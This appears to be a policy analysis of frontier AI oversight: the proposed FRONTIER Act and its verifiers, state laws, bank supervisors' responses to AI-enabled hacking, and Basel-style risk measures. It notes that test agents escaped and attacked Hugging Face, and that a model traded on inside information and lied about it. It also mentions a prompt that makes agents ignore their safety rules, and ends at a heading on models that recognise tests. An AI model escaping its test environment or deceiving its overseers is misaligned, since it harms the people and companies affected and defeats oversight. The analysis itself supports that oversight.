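The annual audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Only the licensed verifier, a private auditor approved by the government, must assess whether the framework was adequate. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on a powerful model but earned only $100 million would not need a licensed verifier, because the requirement applies only to developers with high revenue. A revenue threshold makes sense for a rule about ability to pay, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its sales.

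Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill would therefore share the weakness of Europe's computation threshold, and American officials would have less power to correct it.

### What the verifiers would do

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and how it would keep them up to date. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete. The same would apply if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer of the problem and been ignored.

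The developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and computer systems. The developer could impose reasonable security measures, but the verifier would have to report any important limit on what it saw. The verifier would also examine models that the developer used only internally, which Hassabis's plan for review before release would not cover.

At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any weaknesses, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. If the verifier later learned that an earlier conclusion was wrong, it would have a week to say so. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

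These powers are strong for obtaining information but weaker for requiring corrections. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its report, but none specifically for rejecting its advice. The under secretary's regulations could close that gap, but Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings are a good reason to close it in the statute.

The verifier's standard is also open to dispute. Under it, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects $50 billion of benefits and sees a 4% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $40 billion, so the model passes. A developer could also pass by persuading the verifier to raise its estimate of the benefits, without making the model safer.

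### When the government could stop a model

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The June draft relied entirely on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a model's release, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

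The secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger was urgent enough. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to prove the case and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The developer could challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost the developer $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

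The expiry dates protect developers from orders that stay in force after the reason for them has gone, and the hearing gives developers much more protection than export law does. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not enforce a repeat of the June export controls on that ground, but it could give a different reason.

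The secretary probably could not have used this power in July. The known damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion. The secretary could have argued that agents able to escape a test and attack a company might do much worse next time, but would have needed evidence that such a disaster was "present or impending". A lower threshold would be sensible for short orders that affect only internal tests, because a pause of a few days does little harm and is easy to reverse.

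The department would also need staff who could judge the evidence. Chris Fall, the director of its AI testing centre, left in July after three months. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. The FRONTIER Act contains no such sum, although it gives the under secretary only 180 days to write several complicated sets of rules.

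### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, notes that each very large developer would hire a licensed verifier "of its choice". Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008. The conflict could be worse for AI verifiers because they would have so few customers. If six developers shared three verifiers equally, each verifier would have two clients and would lose half its income by offending one.

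The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the suit concerns a death or serious injury and the plaintiff proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would accept the work without some protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them, but protection this broad means that a careless verifier risks losing only its licence.

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, on 473 industrial plants. Plants in the control group chose and paid their auditors as usual, and those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors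 at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Chimney smoke is also much easier to remeasure than the risk from an AI model. Still, Congress could copy most of the design by having the under secretary assign verifiers at random and pay them from a levy on developers. The bill already includes part of the design, since the under secretary can order an assessment to check an earlier one. Random assignment would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but verifiers could still compete for licences by proposing better methods.

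Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said that lawmakers there were weighing the same conflict of interest (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. He is right that an audit without a clear standard is of little use, but developers' trade groups could delay audits for years by disagreeing about the standard.

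### State laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack may therefore not have qualified, unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition.

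New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and places a new oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Neither law requires outside audits, but Illinois's SB 315 requires them every year from 2028.

Two other California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but if the certifier was lenient, victims would have lost a remedy without gaining any extra safety. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and created a way to report their misconduct. It offered developers less, but would have helped the state notice bad auditors.

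### Federal pre-emption

The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would pre-empt, or override, some state AI laws. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Child-protection rules and general consumer law would survive. AB 1405 might too, since its duties fall on auditors rather than developers.

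Schruers argues that companies need one national standard, and that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), his association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. That figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The argument is also weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general, because the three state laws resemble each other and apply to a few very rich companies.

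Fiefia thinks states should be free to try different approaches while Congress deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. In February the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to his frontier AI bill, which then died there (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). He also objects that the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws is "a lifetime in AI". The version introduced in July covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date.

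The bill's timing could leave a gap in protection. It does not delay pre-emption, but it gives developers a year to publish their federal frameworks. The largest developers would have another year after the first verifier with capacity for a client received its licence. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules a year before the federal ones applied. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, supports the bill but wants state laws to remain until their replacements are ready, according to a statement archived by Capitol Releases.

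### After the midterm elections

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could add their own requirements. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

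A federal minimum would remove the worst risk of pre-emption, which is that a weak national law replaces stronger state ones and then goes out of date. But courts or officials would have to decide which state laws count as stronger. A state might demand incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, and a developer could argue that this was weaker overall than the federal law. Companies would also get much less of the uniformity they want in return for accepting federal rules.

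The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats therefore need Republican support, which makes Obernolte's position important.

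Some Democrats want to go much further. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a public charter, much as national banks do (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so it seems unlikely to accept either proposal.

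At the December event, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler, who heads a privacy group, did not expect one either. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, so developers may well face new state rules before federal ones.

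## Bank supervisors facing frontier AI, and proposals to supervise AI developers the same way

When AI models became good at hacking, bank supervisors could act without a new law because they already had the power to examine banks and make them improve their defences. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced models that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. By early July, the main European and British financial authorities had responded. But they could give orders only to financial firms and some of their suppliers, not to the models' developers.

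### Why the new models worried supervisors

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Models released in late 2025 completed 34% of it on average, and the newest ones could finish it.

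Banks have traditionally relied on attackers being slow. When a software maker releases a patch (a repair for a flaw), attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, but they used to need weeks to build a working attack. The ESRB reports that the new models can build one in less than a day. Suppose a bank takes ten days to test and install a patch. It would finish with eleven days to spare if attackers needed three weeks, but would be exposed for nine days if they needed only one.

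Skipping the testing is also risky, because a faulty update can stop the bank's systems. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost large American companies more than $5 billion. Andrew Bailey (2026), governor of the Bank of England, warned in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* that hurried patching across many firms could become a source of systemic risk even if nobody attacked them. Hillier chairs the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that oversees the Bank of England.

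Bailey also gave reasons not to overstate the threat. A model that succeeds in a simulation may still fail against a well-defended bank. The best models are expensive to run at scale, their developers had restricted access to them, and so far people seemed to have used them mainly for defence. By 22 May Anthropic claimed to have used one of them to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage for some time, but defenders to gain more in the long run. Both Bailey and the ESRB were making forecasts, since there was little evidence yet from real attacks.

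### Letters and warnings

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| April | Bank of England | Its governor warned publicly about Anthropic's Mythos model |
| 15 May | Bank of England, FCA and UK Treasury | Told financial firms what to do about AI-assisted attacks |
| June | ESRB | Raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe", from "elevated" in March |
| 7 July | ESRB, Bank of England and European Central Bank (ECB) | Published a warning, a report and a letter to banks |
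| 31 July | The EU's three financial supervisory authorities | Explained how existing rules applied |
| 28 August | Financial Stability Board | Wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 countries |
| 31 October | ECB | Deadline for banks' action plans |

Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the first two steps, and an ESRB press release reports the change in its rating. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England asked firms and authorities to reconsider whether they could recover from a severe attack. Bailey describes one option, a stand-in facility that would keep a minimum level of service running while a firm rebuilt its own systems.

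The ECB made the most specific demand. In her letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Claudia Buch (2026) gave the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks until the end of October to submit an action plan with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. The letter went to 110 banks, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). ECB staff will compare the plans, which should show which banks are behind.

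Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, also told banks to fix open supervisory findings on technology without delay, which is a sensible priority after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. She postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February to free up banks' technical staff to work on these repairs.

The authorities could move this quickly because they were applying existing rules. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and report serious incidents. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026), from the EU's supervisors of banks, insurers and securities markets (the ESAs), suggests many precautions but adds no requirements.

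The ESAs call DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation" for handling the risk, whereas the ESRB finds that there is no fully effective way to reduce it. Both can be true, because DORA can make each bank protect its own systems, but banks use much of the same software, and a single bank can't repair a flaw in an open-source program that thousands of companies depend on. The ESRB's assessment is more useful for systemic risk.

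In August, the Financial Stability Board, which Bailey also chairs, went further and addressed how developers release their models. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reports that the Board found that many countries lack protocols for developing and deploying advanced models, and called for coordinated protocols. But the Board has no legal power over governments or companies.

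### Do the rules on critical suppliers reach AI developers?

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, point out that AI providers are probably outside the financial regulatory perimeter and often operate in a different country from the supervisor of the bank using them. Authorities have therefore depended on developers' cooperation. Bailey says the Bank of England has been talking to AI companies. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review* cites media reports that Anthropic was expected to brief the Financial Stability Board.

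European authorities could not ensure that their banks had access to the new models for defence. At first, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered the models to institutions in the EU. Both later gave some of these institutions access, but in June American export controls led Anthropic to disable its newest models for everyone, including those institutions.

Britain and the EU have extended financial supervision to some technology suppliers. The British Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if trouble at the company could threaten the financial system. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four: the European or British cloud and technology subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They must follow rules on governance, supply chains and cybersecurity. The designations took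 effect on 13 July, about 18 months after the regime began, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026).

In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) named 19 critical suppliers under DORA, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). The ESAs can inspect these suppliers and fine them for withholding information, but can only recommend changes. If a supplier refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. By the end of July the ESAs had asked relevant suppliers how they were handling the new AI risks, and planned to cover this in their 2027 examinations.

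These rules partly cover AI, because banks can rent OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the big cloud companies, and Google and Microsoft also develop their own models. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the EU's list or among Britain's first four. In January the Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The government could still do this, since its *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) describes a rolling regime to which it may add more companies.

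Designation would still deal with only part of the problem. If a bank uses an AI model to answer customers' questions, rules on critical suppliers could make the developer prepare for an outage. But criminals could use the same model to break into a second bank that has never bought anything from the developer. Rules on the quality of the developer's service do little to protect that bank, and nothing to protect a hospital or a power company.

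Existing records may miss some dependencies too. Under DORA, financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB notes that the register may not cover the suppliers' own suppliers or open-source components, and that some firms are exempt. Bailey has a similar worry about technology companies that serve several industries but are too small to qualify as critical.

In September, Agustín Carstens, a former head of the BIS, said that most of the financial threats from AI lie outside central banks' powers, according to the Financial Times columnist Gillian Tett. A senior regulator told Tett that officials would have to be very creative with the powers they already had. That may be the best they can do for now, but creative use of those powers cannot give a bank supervisor the right to inspect an AI company's unreleased model.

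### Supervising the developers directly

The legal scholar Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), proposes that a public authority supervise frontier AI developers the way bank supervisors oversee large banks. Officials could demand almost any document or record, question staff and decide for themselves what to investigate. They could also delay a model's release, order changes to the model or have it withdrawn.

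Supporters of supervising AI developers like banks propose adopting two features of American bank supervision. Supervisors would receive information through daily or weekly reports and regular meetings, instead of waiting for an annual audit or a new model. Each company would also have a permanent supervisory team, which would learn how the company works and whom to ask.

Suppose a weekly report shows that AI agents in a test tried to contact computers outside the test environment. The examiners could ask for the full logs, speak to the engineers and repeat the test themselves. They could also ask who was monitoring the test and who had the authority to switch the agents off. If the answers were poor, the supervisor could stop similar tests until the company had fixed the problem. None of this would require a written rule about outside connections.

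Supervisors might not have caught the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because examiners reading OpenAI's reports would have known no more than OpenAI did. They would have had a better chance of helping before the test, when they could have asked how OpenAI would notice an escape.

Unlike the pre-release review that Hassabis proposed, continuing access would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, including to build its next model. Supervisors could ask how well the developer protects these models against theft.

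Continuous supervision by permanent teams is expensive, and in its fullest form it exists mainly in banking and nuclear power. It makes sense where an accident could be extremely harmful and there are few firms to watch. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank groups, 120 to 160 in all. Perhaps three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, and supervising them with teams of the same size would take 45 to 120 people. If more companies reached the frontier, the authority could keep permanent teams for the most dangerous ones and examine the others less often.

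AI examiners could work mostly from their own offices and visit the companies when they needed to inspect a model's weights. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, although the American regulator of national banks has often placed staff inside the largest banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants because much of what they check is physical equipment.

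### Embedded evaluators and the Hughes plan

In September Dario Amodei promised to let outside experts work inside Anthropic. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, says the experts would get access cards, computers and almost complete access, so that they could watch the company's systems in operation as well as test them before release. Amodei also asked governments to make such arrangements official, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment at OpenAI. Public accounts do not make clear how far either company had carried out its pledge by early December.

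Evaluators with that much access could learn far more than those who now test finished models from outside. But a bank examiner can make a bank correct a problem, while an invited evaluator can only advise, and the company can end the invitation. Two companies' promises also don't bind a third. The evaluators could still be useful while Congress debates a law, because they would learn which records are worth reading and how many people the work takes.

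Hughes wants Congress to create a public body, which might be called the Office of AI Supervision. Each frontier developer would have a team of examiners who understood the technology and were involved from the early design of a model. The examiners would have the power to enforce corrections and would run exercises in which a company had to show that its staff could override or shut down its systems in an unfamiliar situation.

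The lead examiners would change companies regularly. Hughes notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, limits a lead examiner to five years at one bank, and he suggests three for AI because the technology changes faster. He would also have Congress address the safety of models before other subjects. He thinks lawmakers failed to regulate social media because they tried to deal with teenagers' mental health, privacy and misinformation all at once. Wills similarly worries that a safety supervisor could lose focus if politicians kept giving it other problems to solve.

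Hughes finds the FRONTIER Act inadequate because developers would hire their own evaluators and no public body would supervise the laboratories directly. The first objection is fair. The second is slightly too strong, since Commerce Department officials could order extra assessments or suspend a dangerous model. But the officials would learn about a company mostly from others' reports, and a permanent public team would make them much less dependent on the private verifiers.

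### Capture, pay and secrecy

Permanent teams would increase the risk of regulatory capture, especially if examiners hoped to work for the company later. Examiners also make many judgement calls in private, so outsiders can't easily detect leniency.

Wills lists remedies from banking, including moving examiners between firms, making them wait before joining a company they supervised, comparing how several firms handle the same problem, and appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions. Each remedy has drawbacks. An examiner who moves after three years takes away much of the knowledge that justified a permanent team, and carries one company's secrets to a competitor. A waiting period discourages applicants in a field with only a few major employers, though Congress could limit it to companies the examiner personally supervised.

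Wills also suggests dividing supervision among several agencies so that a company can't easily capture all of them. That seems less promising, since having to reach agreement with officials in Washington slowed Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors. It would be safer to have a second agency review past decisions than to require its approval for new ones.

Pay is a smaller obstacle to staffing an AI supervisor than it appears. An office of 120 people, at an average cost of $500,000 each, would cost $60 million a year. That is 0.2% of the combined revenue of six developers that each earned $5 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a very large developer. Congress could fund the office through a levy on those companies and exempt it from normal civil service pay scales, as it has done for the regulator of national banks. Some AI researchers receive shares worth far more than any such salary,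 so the office would still have to attract people who wanted the work for other reasons. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited some such people.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. It encourages companies to be frank with supervisors, as nuclear operators were with INPO, and publishing details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But the public can't judge a supervisor without seeing its findings. Bailey told MPs that he could describe British firms' readiness for AI attacks only in general terms, because the details were confidential supervisory information. An AI supervisor could publish how many serious findings each developer had yet to fix and how old they were, without describing the flaws. If the Federal Reserve had published such figures in 2022, depositors might have asked Silicon Valley Bank useful questions, but they might also have started the run earlier.

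Supervision also creates a security risk, since a model's weights become easier to steal with each additional person who has access to them. Examiners could reduce the risk by inspecting the weights on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

Even a team of 20 examiners can't read everything that a company with thousands of employees produces. The team has to rely on summaries that the company selects, and managers can discuss an awkward problem in person to avoid leaving a record. Examiners can limit this by reading some raw logs chosen at random and by talking to junior staff as well as executives. A company caught hiding something can also expect much closer inspection. A regulator with less access would have even more trouble finding what a company wanted to hide, so this weakness is a better reason to check the company's summaries than to give up on supervision.

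The lack of an agreed measure of danger seems a more serious problem. Bank examiners can point to a capital ratio, and nuclear inspectors to the estimated chance of damage to a reactor's core. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI model. Supporters see this as a reason to rely on judgement, since a fixed rule would probably measure the wrong thing. They are right about fixed rules, but judgement without a measure is easy to challenge. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors hesitated even though they had plenty of figures, and an AI examiner with only a worrying test result could hesitate for even longer. The law would need to let supervisors issue an order over weak controls without proving that those controls are about to cause a disaster.

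### Whether authorities can keep up

Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada doubt that supervisors can keep up with AI unless they change how they work. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they argue that banks have to adopt AI because their competitors do, while authorities have less money and struggle to hire experts. They expect the gap between banks and authorities to widen.

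Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a bank can use AI to search the rules for ways to hold less capital while taking the same risk. They also warn that in a crisis, many banks' AI systems may react to the same signal by withdrawing funds together, within minutes or hours instead of days. Penalties are another problem, because the threat of a fine or a lost bonus doesn't deter an algorithm. They cite an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law, but it traded on inside information and lied about it.

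The point about penalties is weaker than the others. A fine still affects the managers who decide whether to use the algorithm, and they can restrict it or switch it off. Losses could not deter Knight Capital's program, but the SEC still fined the firm for failing to control it. But managers respond to penalties only if they can tell what their systems are likely to do, and Danielsson and Uthemann are right that banks often can't.

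One proposal would have supervisors build AI into their daily work and connect it directly to banks' AI systems. An authority could use its system to ask a bank's system how the bank would respond to a sudden loss of funding, put the same question to fifty other banks' systems, and find out whether the banks would all sell the same bonds. This would be a real improvement on annual reports, but a bank could prepare its system to give reassuring answers, so the authority would have to compare those answers with what the bank later did.

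Danielsson and Uthemann also propose emergency lending that starts automatically, because a committee may meet too late. The case for this is weaker, because a central bank can't reverse mistaken loans of billions as easily as an exchange can end a trading halt, and private AI systems might learn to create the conditions that trigger the lending.

Another proposal is for authorities in different countries to train a shared AI model without exchanging their confidential data. Each would train it on its own records and share only the resulting weights. The authorities would need extra protection, because researchers have reconstructed training data from shared updates in some experiments. Danielsson and Uthemann are therefore too confident when they say they believe nobody could realistically recover individual records from the weights.

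Some officials have started building their own tools. Tett describes a September event in Cambridge where about 300 teams submitted proposals for AI agents that could help regulators, including agents to track money flows or detect fraud. Many of the most inventive proposals came from countries such as India, Kenya and Rwanda. Tett advises the initiative that hosted the event. A competition is also better evidence of interest than of ability. But supervisors who have built such a tool will probably be harder to mislead about how a company's version works.

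AI could help the supervisors of developers even more, because 20 people can't read millions of lines of agents' logs, but a model can search them for attempts to escape or hide something. The best models for this work come from the companies under supervision. Danielsson and Uthemann estimate that a high-quality system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which few authorities could afford. A supervisor could use one developer's model to check another's logs, provided the model ran on government computers so that neither company saw the other's secrets. It could also use an open-weight model, which would probably be less capable, but no developer could withdraw it. In either case, examiners would have to read a random sample of the logs to find out what the model had missed.

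## Capital buffers, stress tests and resolution plans applied to frontier AI

An examiner inside an AI company would have no figure comparable to a bank's capital ratio. Pranav Mehta of MATS Research proposes three such figures in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a detailed attempt to adapt Basel III to AI. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable and the least regulated. The paper contains no experiments, and most of its numbers are illustrative.

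### A clearinghouse for warnings

The proposal starts with a reporting system. Developers' testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send standard reports to a government clearinghouse. The reports would cover dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches such as stolen weights, and hidden flaws in a model's training. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a working group for that kind of danger, which would already have agreed what to do first, such as cutting a system off from the network.

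Suppose a tester at one company finds a prompt that makes its agents ignore their safety rules. The company can repair its own model without telling anyone. Under Mehta's system, the clearinghouse would look for the same weakness in other companies' models, and an attack that worked at two or more companies within a set period would raise an alert. The clearinghouse would also track what developers have in common, including cloud providers, training data, test suites and staff who move between companies.

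Mehta proposes that in the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and the department's AI testing centre examine them. Neither has the legal power to require such reports, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot.

### Three measures of risk

"Effective compute-at-risk" estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

compute-at-risk = training computation × autonomy × reach

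Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. A model with an autonomy of 1 acts as freely as the most independent system in the industry, and a model with a reach of 1 affects as many users and other systems as the most widely used one.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. The model can use many tools and work alone for long periods, so its autonomy is 0.8. Only some of the company's staff use it, so its reach is 0.1. Its compute-at-risk is therefore 10²⁶ × 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 × 10²⁴. The developer then connects the model to software that thousands of customers rely on. This raises its reach to 0.5 and its compute-at-risk fivefold, to 4 × 10²⁵, although the model itself has not changed. A threshold based only on training computation, like the EU's, would treat the two situations the same.

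If a developer discloses too little for anyone to score its model precisely, Mehta would use the highest plausible scores. Scores of 0.9 for autonomy and 0.6 for reach would give the same model a compute-at-risk of 5.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier in the paper's example starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the lack of disclosure alone would put the model in that tier.

The formula's main weakness is that it scores the reach a developer has given a model, which may be much less than the reach the model can obtain. The agents OpenAI was testing in July would probably have scored low until they broke out and attacked Hugging Face. Mehta would set a small minimum reach for very capable models, but nobody knows how large it should be.

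The second measure counts hours of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has good access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, permission to retrain the model 0.7, heavy use through the developer's interface 0.4, and ordinary use 0.2. Mehta gives this example:

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
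|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model has had 1,680 hours of testing, but after weighting, these fall well short of the example's minimum of 1,000 hours. To close the gap, the developer's own team would need about 1,370 more hours, while the government institute would need 412 if it had full access. This gives the developer a good reason to give outside testers access. But weighted hours measure effort, and 1,000 hours of poor testing may find fewer problems than 50 hours of good testing.

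The third measure, the "alignment robustness score", rates from 0 to 1 how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when people try to trick it or its task changes. The example model scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, so its developer would have to restrict its network access, stop it from changing production software, and give it no new users or tools until independent evaluators had examined it.

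### Parallels with Basel III

| Basel III | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Stricter controls on models that do badly on the three measures |
| Surcharge for the most important banks | Stricter requirements for "systemically important" AI companies |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities grow quickly |
| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing use, safety tests and incidents |
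| Living wills | Plans for shutting down or retiring a model |
| Central banks' technical staff | A government unit with its own machine-learning experts |

For the countercyclical controls, Mehta proposes a "Capability Surge Index". It would measure the growth rate of the most important developers' combined compute-at-risk over the past few weeks or quarters. It would also include progress on standard tests of AI agents and whether models had crossed danger thresholds set in advance. Officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide whether to tighten the controls, as bank authorities do when credit grows faster than the economy. A model that crossed a danger threshold could face tighter controls immediately.

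The formula's autonomy scores would weaken this index because they compare each model with the most autonomous one in the industry. If every developer doubled its models' autonomy at the same time, the scores would stay the same and compute-at-risk would not rise, even though the whole industry had become more dangerous. The index's other inputs might reflect the change, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be a simpler solution.

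Mehta would also relax the controls when progress slowed, partly because companies and politicians might then tolerate them for longer. The parallel with bank buffers is weak here. Authorities release a bank's buffer in a downturn so that the bank can absorb losses that have arrived, but existing AI models remain just as capable when progress slows.

### Failure modes

Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail. Developers could capture the regulator, manipulate the measures, or rush to cross a threshold before stricter controls arrive. The cost of complying could protect the largest companies. Strict rules could slow useful research or push it into secrecy, and some countries might not adopt them. Officials could also abuse their power, for example by using safety reports to spy on companies or to punish one that was out of political favour.

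That last danger is serious, because Commerce Department officials have already used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to disable two models. Mehta suggests limiting by law what officials may do with the reports, keeping weights and users' data out of them, letting companies challenge decisions in court, and making the system expire unless Congress renews it.

Mehta borrows a safeguard against manipulation from Basel III, which limits how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Each developer would publish its own estimate of compute-at-risk alongside one from a standard scoring table, so that outsiders could see any large difference. This should work better for reach than for autonomy, since an auditor can count users and connected systems.

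### Why testing hours are not capital

A bank with $34 of capital can lose $10 and stay open because its capital and its losses are both money. A developer can't use 588 hours of testing to repair a power grid or compensate someone's family. Testing can make a disaster less likely if the developer acts on the results, but it can't absorb any of the harm. The controls in Mehta's proposal are more like limits on a bank's lending, since restricting a model's network access or number of users reduces how far a failure can spread.

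Bank regulators can also draw on long records of losses. A bank with 100,000 mortgages and a 1% annual default rate has about 1,000 defaults a year, enough to check its estimates. Frontier AI has no record of catastrophes. Five years without one would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual risk as high as 45%. So no one can show from experience that the strictest tier should start at 5 × 10²⁵ rather than at a tenth of that.

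Mehta replies that bank risk weights are also rough estimates, but regulators find them useful. Someone has to write an estimate down, connect it to a particular control and let outsiders review it. The Basel Committee's comparison of banks' models partly supports Mehta's point, since the models mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier.

That is a good reason to use the scores to decide which models to examine first, but not to treat a good score as proof of safety. Banks see real defaults every year that can expose a bad estimate, while AI developers have no such data on catastrophes. Mehta acknowledges the danger of false assurance and wants pilot exercises to test the measures before anyone relies on them.

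### Models that recognise a test

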